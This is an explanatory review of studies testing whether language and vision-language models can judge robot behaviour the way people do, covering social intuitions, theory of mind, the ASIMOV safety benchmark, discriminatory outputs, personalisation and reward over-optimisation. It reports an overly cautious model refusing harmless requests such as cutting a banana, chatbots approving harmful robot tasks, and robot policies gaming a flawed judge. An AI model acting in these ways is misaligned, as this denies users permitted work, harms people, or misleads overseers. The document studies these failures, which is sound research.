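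Other studies ask people to judge the robot's behaviour after training. In *ROOT* (2026), a panel of VLMs scored the style and coordination of learned movements such as a four-legged robot's canter. Separately, people watched pairs of videos and chose the one that better matched the description. A test like this can show that people like the result, but not how often the model's individual judgements matched theirs.

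## Do models share people's sense of how a robot should behave around them?

A robot can bring someone a cup of tea without spilling it and still drive between two people who are talking, forcing both to step back. Comparing how well robots do their tasks can easily miss this kind of fault. People also have opinions about when a robot should apologise, how close it should come and which instructions it should refuse. A model that labels behaviour for a robot in a home or a hospital has to predict these opinions too.

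### Three user studies repeated with language models

In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) asked five language models the questions from three user studies, which had 186, 126 and 239 participants.

In one study, people watched 16 videos of a robot in situations such as knocking a box off a table or failing to reach a packet of crisps. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the robot should then apologise, explain why it had acted that way, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. The models received a written description of each video and rated the same options on the same scale.

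The other two studies, by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, used very short stories. In one story, a man with high blood pressure asks a robot nurse for a second cup of coffee, and it gives him tea instead. Participants rated how desirable, intentional and surprising each action was. Some read about a robot and others about a person doing the same thing.

Wachowiak and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two sets of ratings place the same items.

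| Model | How a robot should communicate | How people judge behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 without instruction training | Same score every time | −0.08 |

These averages combine several questions, and on communication GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.66 for carrying on without comment to 0.94 for asking for help. Each correlation is based on only 16 scenarios, and with so few, a correlation of 0.82 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94.

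GPT-4 probably did not get these results by memorising published answers. The data from the communication study were not yet public when the researchers ran the models. When they reworded the stories from one of the other studies, GPT-4's average correlation was still 0.81.

It is harder to say whether GPT-4 predicted people's ratings as well as another person would have. Wachowiak and colleagues compared its predictions with the participants' average ratings, which are easier to match than one person's answers. They don't report how closely individual participants matched that average.

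### How a strong correlation can hide a large bias

GPT-4's ratings nearly always favoured the robot talking. It usually gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to the robot saying what was happening and to the robot saying what it would do next, including in many situations where people gave between 1 and 3. On average, its ratings for these two acts were 1.8 points higher than people's.

A rank correlation cannot detect this, because it uses only the order of the ratings. Suppose people and a model rate whether a robot should announce its next action in five situations:

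| Situation | People's average rating | Model's rating | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.8 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 2.3 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| D | 2.8 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| E | 3.9 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Tied ratings share the average of their ranks. The usual formula for n items is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

The ranks differ by 0.5 in four situations, so the squared differences add up to 1, and the correlation is 1 − 6/120 = 0.95. This formula is slightly off when there are ties, but the exact value also rounds to 0.95. However, the model's ratings are on average 1.8 points higher than people's. A robot that announced its next action whenever the rating was above 3 would do so in four of the five situations using the model's ratings, but in only one using people's.

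The effect of such a bias on preference labels depends on which behaviours are compared. If both segments show a robot announcing its next action, the model adds the same 1.8 points to each and its choice doesn't change. If only one robot speaks, the bias can reverse the label. For example, if people give 2.3 to announcing the next action and 3.5 to carrying on in silence, a model that adds 1.8 points to the first and 0.5 to the second will rate them 4.1 and 4.0, and prefer the robot that talks. A reward model trained on many such labels would teach the robot to talk when people would rather it stayed silent.

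The published correlations do not show how often this would happen, because Wachowiak and colleagues calculated them separately for each act. GPT-4 could rank the 16 situations almost correctly both for apologies and for requests for help, and still fail to predict which of the two acts people would prefer in a given situation.

GPT-4 also rated robots' actions as more desirable than people did, by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from −5 to 5. The models overrated actions such as a robot knocking out a fleeing burglar and a robot tutor giving a student the A she needed to pass the semester.

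### Where the agreement broke down

De Graaf and Malle found that people judge some actions differently depending on whether a robot or a human performs them. For each of these actions, Wachowiak and colleagues calculated the difference between the rating for a robot and the rating for a human, then correlated GPT-4's differences with people's. The correlation was 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise.

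The models tended to give an action the same score whether a person or a robot performed it. GPT-4 can therefore do well on most stories about robots by judging the action as if a person had done it, but this approach fails where people hold robots to a different standard. The answer format may have contributed to the matching scores, because the models had to give whole numbers, and a half-point difference that shows up in an average of many people's ratings could vanish from a single rating.

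Asking GPT-4 to think step by step made its answers less like people's. The average correlation fell by 0.15 for communication, by 0.12 for judging behaviour and by 0.24 for the differences between robots and humans. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that these questions depend on intuition and cannot be answered by logic. In RL-VLM-F, by contrast, robots mostly did better when the model described the images before choosing. This may be because describing a picture is a different kind of task from reasoning towards a social judgement.

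Agreement was also lower when GPT-4 was given video frames instead of written descriptions. The researchers gave a version with vision one frame every three seconds from the original videos, about eight per video, along with a transcript of any speech. Its average correlation on communication was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4 with written descriptions. It described only half of the videos correctly. It mistook an empty box for a successful grasp, and it failed to identify a robot as rude for making people step out of its way. It also reported that a robot had succeeded without mentioning how inefficiently the robot had moved.

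All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The open models in R2S-Eval, from 2026, agreed with people on most pairs of robot-arm videos, so current models may well make fewer perceptual mistakes. Better perception would not necessarily fix the bias towards talking or the failure to distinguish robots from humans, since both appeared even when the models had accurate written descriptions.

### What the observer knows

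People judge a robot by what they can see and what they expect. Suppose a robot takes a detour because its sensors have detected a wet floor. Someone who can't see the wet patch may find the detour odd, but a model may rate it as sensible if its prompt mentions the wet floor. To predict the person's opinion, the model has to account for what that person knows, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.

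*Preference Proxies* (2023), a workshop paper with a user study of 17 people, examined whether language models could stand in for people in this way. It looked at people's preferences for explicable behaviour, meaning behaviour that matches what an observer expects, and their preferences in specifying sub-tasks when they work in a team with an AI system.

The same group followed it with a larger test. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of five settings and four qualities of behaviour:

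- Explicable behaviour is close to what the observer expects.
- Legible behaviour helps the observer to tell which goal the robot is pursuing.
- Predictable behaviour helps the observer to tell how the robot will finish its plan.
- Obfuscatory behaviour keeps several possible goals open, so that the observer can't tell which is the real one.

In one situation, a robot called Fetch has to take a block to a place on its left or one on its right. It picks up the block and takes one step to the left. This is legible because the observer can now tell where it is going.

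A hundred people, 20 for each setting, answered questions about these situations. They averaged at least 69 per cent correct on every question except two about a package-delivery robot. GPT-4 also did well, and people generally agreed with its explanations. A statistical test found no significant difference between its answers and people's. But that test compares only the overall spread of answers, so a model could pass it even if its answers differed from people's in particular situations.

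Verma and colleagues then made small changes to the text. When they added an irrelevant detail, such as a label on the robot with the words "Not a Legible Agent", GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four qualities of behaviour. They also tried adding a sentence stating that the human observer could not see the robot, which made "Can't say" the right answer. They added "Can't say" to the options, but GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 situations.

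GPT-4 seems to have judged whether the plan itself was legible or predictable and ignored whether the observer was able to judge this. Taking the observer into account would not have changed the answers in the original situations, so the high scores there don't show whether GPT-4 did so.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 each question ten times and found that it switched between yes and no. This is weaker evidence, because the published chart is for a temperature of 2, the setting that makes the model's output most random.

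To see how people cope with similar changes, Verma and colleagues showed 20 new participants videos of a real Fetch robot moving the block. In the unaltered video, 90 per cent recognised the movement as legible, compared with 85 per cent when the robot had a label in print too small to read. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75 per cent correctly answered "Can't say" and the rest answered "No". GPT-4 with vision, given frames from the blurred video, replied that it could not see the robot acting but still answered the legibility question incorrectly.

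This comparison covers only one of the 20 situations. People never saw the altered versions of the other 19. Those versions describe the robot's movements to the reader but state that the observer cannot see them, so some human readers might have made mistakes too. But the result fits other work on theory of mind. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Max van Duijn and others in which the strongest models beat children aged seven to ten on standard tests, then did worse when the researchers rewrote some of the tests.

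### Recognising danger

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise instructions that a robot should not follow. Each item in its benchmark, ASIMOV, describes a scene, often with an image, and gives an instruction, such as to leave a kitchen while the stove is on. The model must say whether the instruction is undesirable.

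Few photographs show robots in dangerous situations, so researchers at Google DeepMind made their own. For each ordinary picture of a home or office, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it. Gemini then wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for the new scene. Other questions came from hospital records of real injuries or from ethical dilemmas in science fiction. People voted on 1,140 of the instructions, and their votes served as the right answers.

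Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 83.6 per cent of the time over the whole benchmark. On the injury questions, it scored 89.7 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.6 per cent. With only 163 human labels in the injury set, chance could shift either score by about five points, so the two models are effectively tied. This suggests that writing the questions gave Gemini little advantage.

Sermanet and colleagues tried to improve these scores by adding a "constitution", a list of rules, to the prompt. On the injury questions, the best constitution raised Gemini's score to 94.7 per cent. Using Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as the constitution lowered it to 87.6 per cent.

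The content of the rules may not explain all of the gains. Over the whole benchmark, a constitution consisting only of "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent, almost three percentage points more than no constitution, although it gives the model almost no new information. Adding a constitution also changes the question from whether an instruction is undesirable to whether it violates the rules. Sermanet and colleagues consider the first question more ambiguous.

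Long, specific constitutions helped more clearly when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. Gemini's agreement with people fell to 33.6 per cent without a constitution, but was 80.9 per cent with the best one, which had 128 rules and about 300,000 characters. That score is probably a little too high, because the best constitution was picked from 339 tested on the same questions.

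In a live demonstration, rules also led the model to refuse harmless requests. It would not allow someone to cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It rejected cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues note that people disagree about whether an egg is one.

A single accuracy figure counts wrongly refusing to cut a banana the same as wrongly agreeing to crush rubbish beside a curious child. The second mistake is far worse for a robot that learns from such judgements. The questions also make the model's task much easier. Sermanet and colleagues point out that many of the generated instructions are recognisably good or bad without the picture, whereas a model that labels video has to detect the hazard from the footage.

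### Treating people differently

An average over many people and situations can hide poor treatment of a few people. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested for such treatment by changing only the description of the person in a prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B (a small open model) sentences to complete, such as one in which an office-cleaning robot predicts whether a room will be clean, acceptable or dirty, and compared the probabilities of the possible endings.

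GPT-3.5 gave "dirty" a probability of at least 0.8 for rooms whose occupants were described as "Gypsy", as having ADHD, or as children, teenagers or young. It rarely gave the word any weight for anyone else, including people described as "Romani". Since "Romani" and "Gypsy" refer to the same group, the model was apparently responding to the bad associations of the word "Gypsy". It also assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in manufacturing work. Asked to pick someone to help cook dinner, it chose a non-disabled person over a disabled one in almost every pairing, whatever the disability.

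Mistral 7B had the robot show disgust when it met Jewish, Muslim, Christian or Iraqi people, and fear when it met Arab people. Bias also affected advantaged groups, as both models tended to give white and able-bodied people low priority in a rescue.

Sentence completion may bring out associations that a chat model would suppress, and both models are now old. The prompts also named personal characteristics that a sensible designer would leave out. But a vision-language model that compares videos can detect a wheelchair or a headscarf even if the prompt doesn't mention it. If it preferred videos in which the robot kept further from some people, the reward model would learn to reward that distance.

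Like other clustered errors, this would barely affect a measure of overall agreement. If a wheelchair user appears in 2 per cent of the test pairs, getting them all wrong lowers the score by at most two percentage points. Agreement with people is also a doubtful standard here, because raters who share a prejudice will agree with a model that has learned it. A fairness test therefore needs a rule about equal treatment as well as human ratings.

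Azeem and colleagues also gave 31 harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023 and asked whether each task was acceptable for a robot:

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (LLaMA-2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

All four chatbots accepted one task, taking away people's mobility aids. Wording made a big difference. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A model that labels robot behaviour is given actions without an incriminating name like "sexual predation", so tests that describe only the action are closer to its job.

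Azeem and colleagues count a system as unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers would with a critical aircraft part, so all four chatbots failed. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether to let a model run a robot, but one run per question gives little evidence of how often each chatbot would make these mistakes. The researchers also counted it as a failure if a chatbot rated a harmful task as feasible. This is more debatable, because a chatbot can recognise that a robot probably could collect other people's credit cards without approving of it.

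### Can a model replace research participants?

Psychologists are having a similar debate about whether language models can replace human participants in experiments, and Wachowiak and colleagues summarise both sides. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral judgements and people's. They propose using models to generate hypotheses and test study designs, but acknowledge that the models capture little of the variety in human answers and lean towards the views of certain countries, income groups and genders.

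Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues disagree in *AI Language Models Cannot Replace Human Research Participants* (2023). They question how informative a model's answers are, and argue that a finding from a model is not valid until researchers have tested it on people. If so, a model may help researchers choose an experiment, but they still have to run it. Azeem and colleagues cite William Agnew and others' further objection that synthetic participants defeat the purpose of research meant to represent and include people.

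The robot studies give some support to the limited use of models to choose which scenarios to test. GPT-4 ranked situations in roughly the same order as people did, even on data it could not have seen. A researcher with 50 possible scenarios and money to test ten could reasonably use its ratings to pick ones that seem likely to differ. The same ratings would be a poor guide to how much people want a robot to talk, because they are nearly two points too high.

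But the studies also show why the objection matters. Researchers often want to know how people's reactions to robots differ from their reactions to humans, and GPT-4's answers were nearly useless for predicting those differences in desirability and surprise. Nobody could have known this from its strong correlations on the individual stories, or known from its good results on Verma and colleagues' original situations that it would ignore a blindfolded observer. In both cases, the researchers found the fault only because they had human answers or a known right answer to compare with.

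A model that gives one answer per question also loses the disagreement among people. If half the participants rate an announcement 1 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, a rating no participant gave. Some researchers try to restore the variety by giving the model a different persona in each prompt, as Aher and colleagues did in 2023 to simulate groups of participants. But a model given a persona could easily return a stereotype of the group instead of its members' views, given how GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B responded to a few words about a person's religion or disability.

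## Can a model predict what one particular person wants?

Suppose 60 per cent of the people in an office want a delivery robot to pass them quickly and the other 40 per cent want it to pass slowly. A model that always predicts "quickly" matches the majority preference but is wrong about 40 per cent of the people.

Varying the answers does not solve this. If the model answered "quickly" for a random 60 per cent of people and "slowly" for the rest, it would reproduce the split perfectly. But its chance of being right about any one person would be

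0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

which is worse than always giving the majority's answer. To get above 60 per cent, the model needs to know something about the person.

Training a single reward model makes the problem worse. If labels split 60 to 40 in favour of passing quickly, the model scores passing quickly higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. The gap is small because people disagree, but a policy trained to maximise the reward always chooses the higher-scoring behaviour, so the robot passes everyone quickly.

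### Many answers from one model

Researchers sometimes ask one model the same question many times to get a range of opinions. The variation in its answers shows how unsure the model is, rather than how much people differ. Even when a question divides people almost evenly, a model that is certain which answer is most common will give that answer nearly every time.

Giving the model a different persona for each answer should help, but tests of this in surveys and other text tasks have mostly been discouraging. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared simulated answers with those from a long-running survey of American voters. With both GPT-4 and the largest Llama model, 80 per cent of demographic subgroups were nearly unanimous on a question about abortion, with more than 95 per cent of the simulated people in each giving the same answer. On immigration, nearly every subgroup was that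 uniform.

A model can get the typical answer right and still lose the variation around it, which *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the "average persona" problem. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that more detailed personas increased diversity, but the gain levelled off early. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on personas made the simulated population narrower without making each persona more faithful.

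Using several different models may not help much, since their answers tend to be similar. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a study of emotional norms in different cultures, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other but only 0.47 with people's. The models' answers usually varied less than people's, but for Mexican and Chilean personas, two models gave answers about friendly feelings that were at least as varied.

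### Playing a known person

A realistic spread of answers is little use to a robot if the model assigns the answers to the wrong people. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of "digital twins", models set up to answer as particular real people. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 measures, and their correlation with the answers of the people they imitated did not get much above 0.2.

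The most detailed test of this kind involved chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chat models and rank them. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each person, using that person's demographic details, a description of their values and a statement they had written about how AI should behave. In that role, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the models.

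| | Picked the person's favourite | Average rank correlation with the person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The person's own ratings from the same session | 68.8% | 0.57 |

People are not fully consistent with themselves, so the last row is a realistic upper limit. Even with access to the conversations, GPT-4o got only about a third of the way from guessing to that limit.

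GPT-4o's results for the group looked much better. Its rankings gave the four chat models overall scores that had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores from people's rankings. A high correlation is not very surprising with only four models, and GPT-4o still put the top two in the wrong order. A developer who checked only the group result could easily conclude that the simulated users were good substitutes for the real ones.

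The same study also gives some evidence that a model of average preferences can be good enough. Kirk and colleagues trained one chat model on everyone's pooled preferences and another that also adapted to each individual. People rated the adapted model only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. They also preferred a model with no description of the user in its prompt to one with a description, although this was largely because the second model's replies were shorter.

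People seem to want similar things from a chatbot, such as longer and more specific replies. They may differ more about robots, as the split between safety and efficiency in the FARPLS interviews suggests. Without a similar test on robots, it is hard to say how much accuracy a model would lose by predicting the average preference instead of each person's own.

### Matching a path to a request

The task is easier if the person says what they want, but the model still has to connect the words to the robot's movements. *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (Wu, Zhang and Brandão, 2026) tested this with 558 problems in simulated homes. For each problem, a conventional planning program found 50 routes from start to goal, grouped similar ones, and drew one route from each group on a picture as a trail of coloured dots. The VLM received a request, such as moving a can while staying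 away from the lamp, then rated each drawn route out of 100 and named the colour of the best one.

| Type of request | Qwen2.5-VL, robot moving through a room | Qwen2.5-VL, robot arm at a table |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to objects | 74.4% | 66.3% |
| Style of path, such as straight or zigzag | 63.9% | – |
| Overall | 71.4% | 65.5% |

The paper's headline result of 71.4 per cent covers only the 126 problems about moving through a room. Qwen2.5-VL was correct about 67 per cent of the time when the 432 problems with the arm are included. GPT-4o did worse on the room problems but had the best score for the arm's path style, at 69.5 per cent.

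The models often failed to identify the shortest or longest path, although a planning program can calculate this exactly. Sometimes they chose a colour that was not in the picture. They did better with all the paths in one image than with a separate image for each.

Fine-tuning smaller models on 98 examples raised their accuracy by 10 to 57 percentage points, and the best reached 75 per cent. The test set had only 28 problems, so chance could shift the 75 per cent figure by about 16 points. The result suggests that models can learn this skill from a few examples, but it doesn't establish how well they learn it.

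The researchers wrote the requests and chose the right answers themselves. No user judged whether the selected path matched what they had in mind, so the test measures whether a model understands a request, not whether the result would please a user. Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o are also old models now.

### A choice and a reason

When someone compares two clips and prefers the one in which the robot moved slowly, kept its distance and reached its goal, the label alone does not show which of these mattered. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) let people add a remark explaining their choice and used GPT-4 to interpret it.

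The program gives GPT-4 the remark and a fixed list of features. For a robot moving among people, the list was distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed. GPT-4 picks the features the person mentioned and reports, for each one, whether the person approved and whether the value was high or low. From "moved at a slower pace", it should pick speed and label it positive and low. The program then searches the preferred clip for the stretch where that feature was lowest or highest, and treats that stretch as the moment the person meant.

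The reward model learns from the choice and these moments together:

loss = preference loss − a × (score of praised moments) + b × (score of criticised moments)

Here a and b are positive weights, so reducing the loss raises the reward for what the person praised and lowers it for what they criticised. (The published equations have the two signs the other way round, which conflicts with the aim stated in the paper.)

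In two simulated tasks, robots learned faster from 200 comparisons with reasons than from 400 without. A program supplied the reasons, so this part of the study did not test GPT-4. The reasons were useful when added to the choices but did not replace them. On the running task, the full method earned a reward of 2,378, compared with 635 when the robot learned from the highlighted moments alone.

Holk and colleagues also recruited 40 online workers, who watched clips of a simulated Pepper robot crossing a corridor with three people in it. Each worker compared 20 pairs of clips. Half of the workers could add reasons, and did so for 61 per cent of their choices. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward just above 0.8, and the one trained without them reached about 0.6.

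Judged against one human labeller, GPT-4's interpretations were 85.7 per cent accurate in identifying features, 77.1 per cent for approval or disapproval, and 80 per cent for high or low values. In 11.5 per cent of cases it added a feature that the person had not mentioned, usually one that fitted the general goal described in the prompt. GPT-4 was apparently filling in what a sensible person would want from the robot, which could hide the wishes that make one person different from another.

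The study also doesn't show that the method can personalise a robot. Holk and colleagues pooled the answers of all 20 people in each group, so the robot learned a compromise between them. They trained a more cautious robot by using only the safety features, but they chose those features themselves. The same method could work with one person's remarks, if that person were willing to give enough of them.

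### Comments that rewrite the judge

In the PrefCLM feeding study, Wang and colleagues adapted a robot to individuals by changing the LLM-written scoring functions in response to what each person said. They recruited ten staff and students from one Chinese university, with an average age of 24.5, to try the Jaco, a robot arm made to assist disabled people.

The arm started with a policy already trained in simulation to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Each participant described how they would like the arm to behave, and GPT-4o wrote ten scoring functions with that description in the prompt. After each of three rounds of training, which took about two hours each, the physical arm demonstrated what it had learned and the participant commented on it.

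After each comment, every copy of GPT-4o revised its own function. If a participant found the path too direct, one copy might give more weight to smoothness while another added a criterion for curvature. The program then relabelled the old segments along with the new ones and retrained the reward model. A comment could therefore change thousands of labels without the participant comparing any clips.

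At the end, each participant tried three versions of the arm without knowing which was which. One used PrefCLM, one used a similar system with a single scoring function, and one used the original policy. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated both adapted versions as more satisfying than the original. They also rated PrefCLM above the single-function system for satisfaction and for how personal its behaviour felt.

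A study of ten young people from one university is weak evidence about the older and disabled people who are most likely to use such an arm. The participants liked the result, but Wang and colleagues did not ask them to compare pairs of runs themselves, so it is unknown how often the labels matched the choices they would have made.

The ratings may not reflect personalisation either. The original policy had less training than the adapted one, and the comments may have led to a gentler arm that anyone would have liked. A better test would have each participant also try an arm adapted to somebody else, to see whether they preferred their own.

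### Spoken feedback from people with paralysis

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with people closer to the intended users. Ten adults with paralysis, with an average age of 45, watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen, then gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing.

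| Method | Time | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Comparing pairs of settings | 30 min (limit) | About 41 of 153 pairs |
| Talking or typing freely | 6 min 16 s | Yes |

The participants took about 44 seconds for each comparison and found the work exhausting. This is a strong argument for using an LLM, because the usual form of preference learning requires the most effort from people who tire most easily. But the questionnaire was even quicker and didn't need an LLM. Shankar and colleagues object that someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new robot ability or setting.

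To turn the remarks into rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash first related each remark to the person's physical and psychological needs, using a standard framework from occupational therapy. It then wrote a default for each setting, with reasons and exceptions, such as keeping further away when approaching someone's weaker side. Finally, it converted these into simple yes-or-no decision trees. The program repeated the process ten times, and GPT-5.1 picked the version with the fewest structural faults.

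Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences into the trees and found no mistakes. The participants generally agreed that the settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what the participants had said. However, no robot ran the rules, so the participants were approving a description of behaviour they had not experienced. The study also did not compare the rules with the questionnaire answers, which would have shown whether the LLM captured people's preferences as well as the questionnaire did.

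### Inferring a preference and knowing when to ask

People also reveal preferences without stating them. Someone steering a robot to a bin might drive straight over a shirt on the floor but go around a drill, even though the instruction is the same. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) used such changes in behaviour to work out what mattered to the person.

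Their program looks for two demonstrations that differ by more than a set amount in a way the instruction cannot explain. It tells GPT-4 the instruction, which objects are in each scene, and that the behaviour changed. GPT-4 suggests possible reasons for the change and gives each a probability. For the drill, it might suggest that the person wants to avoid electronics.

The program then measures how uncertain GPT-4 is by calculating the entropy of these probabilities:

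entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all the suggested reasons)

If three reasons have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39 (using natural logarithms). If four reasons each have a probability of 0.25, it is 1.39. The program accepts the most likely reason if the entropy is below a threshold of 1.0, and asks the person if it is above.

Once the preference is settled, GPT-4 identifies the objects that matter and the program hides the rest of the image. The robot learns by imitating the demonstrations, so the method uses no preference labels or reward model. A system that uses labels could include the inferred preference in its prompt.

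Peng and colleagues first tested the guesses alone on nine simulated tasks with widely shared preferences, such as not sweeping food across a hot stove. Robots given the inferred preference tended to do better than those without it, but the difference was statistically significant on only four. A real Spot robot that had seen someone avoid a drill also learned to avoid a laptop. The paper gives no success rates for this demonstration.

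They then tested personal preferences, such as a favourite food, with 12 people aged 18 to 29. GPT-4's entropy was higher on these tasks, as it should be, since nothing in the scene could show someone's favourite food. On all three tasks, robots that asked succeeded more often than robots that guessed. The best method that didn't involve asking ignored preferences altogether, so guessing a personal preference had no clear benefit. Participants also found stating a preference in words much less effort than editing a list of relevant features.

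The program's weakness is that it asks the person only when GPT-4 is unsure. Suppose that a woman steers around the drill because it belongs to a neighbour and she doesn't want to damage it. GPT-4 may be 90 per cent sure that she avoids electronics, so the program won't ask her, and the robot will avoid her own laptop but drive over the neighbour's gloves. A confident guess is most likely to be wrong about people with unusual reasons. The entropy threshold was also set using the same tasks that showed the difference in uncertainty, so it might not work as well on other tasks.

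### Interpreting and guessing

A model interprets a preference when it turns someone's own words into something a robot can use, such as a lower speed. It guesses when it supplies a preference the person has not expressed. The evidence is better for interpreting than for guessing, although the studies differ too much to compare their scores directly. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested both in one benchmark, using 1,300 preferences of 100 invented chatbot users. The models followed preferences less well when users hinted at them than when they stated them outright, and also had trouble applying them to new situations.

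A person who says "that scared me" has not said how slow the robot should go, so even a careful interpretation includes some guesswork. The therapists in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted more guesswork, and marked the system down for not using a diagnosis to adjust settings before the person complained. A diagnosis may be a sensible basis for choosing a starting speed, but two people with the same diagnosis can want different things.

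People prefer to be asked. Participants in PRISM-X gave methods that learn from stated preferences or ratings an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics and chat history. Stated preferences can also last. Two years after describing how they wanted AI to behave, 92 per cent of participants agreed that the description still fitted. Preferences about a robot may change faster as people get used to it. The therapists pointed out that someone who wants frequent announcements in the first week may find them annoying later, and that Shankar and colleagues' system would keep making them until the person objected.

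## What goes wrong when a robot is optimised against a model's opinion?

A model that predicts preferences well for ordinary behaviour can still be a poor guide for training, because training changes the behaviour being scored. The policy shifts towards whatever scores highly, including behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake. Over-optimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the learned reward while the robot gets worse at doing what people wanted.

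### How training finds the mistakes

The robot is optimised against a reward model that imperfectly approximates a language model's judgements, which in turn imperfectly approximate people's preferences. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes how errors build up from the labels through the reward model to the policy.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and a VLM compares images from one fixed camera. In the early clips, the gripper is usually high only when it has lifted the cup, so the reward model learns to reward a high gripper. The policy then learns to raise an empty gripper, which is easier. The error is in the reward model, and new labels can correct it. The VLM compares the new clips and prefers those in which the cup has left the table, and the reward model learns from these labels to take the cup into account.

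Later, the robot holds the cup in front of the shelf, so that from the camera's angle the cup appears to be standing on it. The VLM prefers this to a clip in which the cup is halfway up. This time the error is in the VLM's own judgement, so new labels repeat it instead of averaging it out. GPT-4's tendency to overrate robots that talk would also persist with new labels.

This can happen without the robot having any notion of deceiving anyone, because the learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, including behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly.

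### The best of a thousand

A simple selection problem shows how much harm a judge's errors can do. Take 1,000 candidate behaviours whose true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score for each is its true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

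Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true quality behind such a score. When both means are 0, it is

expected true quality = score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Both variances are 1 here, so the winner's true quality averages half of 4.6, or 2.3. The other half is error, because a candidate that the judge overrates is more likely to win. A perfect judge would have picked a candidate with a quality of 3.2.

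Choosing from more candidates still helps in this example, although the gap between score and quality widens. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind cannot by themselves make the result worse.

Rare, very large errors in a judge's scores can lead optimisation to select a bad candidate. Suppose a judge is exactly right about 99 candidates in 100 and hugely overrates the remaining one. The sizes of these errors vary so much that, whenever the set contains any overrated candidates, the one with the largest error wins regardless of its quality.

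| Candidates | Moderate errors: winning score | Moderate errors: true quality | Rare, huge errors: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Ten candidates usually include no overrated one, so the judge with rare errors does better at first. A thousand candidates include about ten overrated ones, and one of them almost always wins. The winner is then no better on average than a candidate picked at random.

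The judge that is worse to optimise against would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. On random pairs, the judge with rare errors picks the better candidate 99 per cent of the time, while the judge with moderate errors does so 75 per cent of the time. High label accuracy therefore gives little protection once a policy has searched widely enough to find the rare errors.

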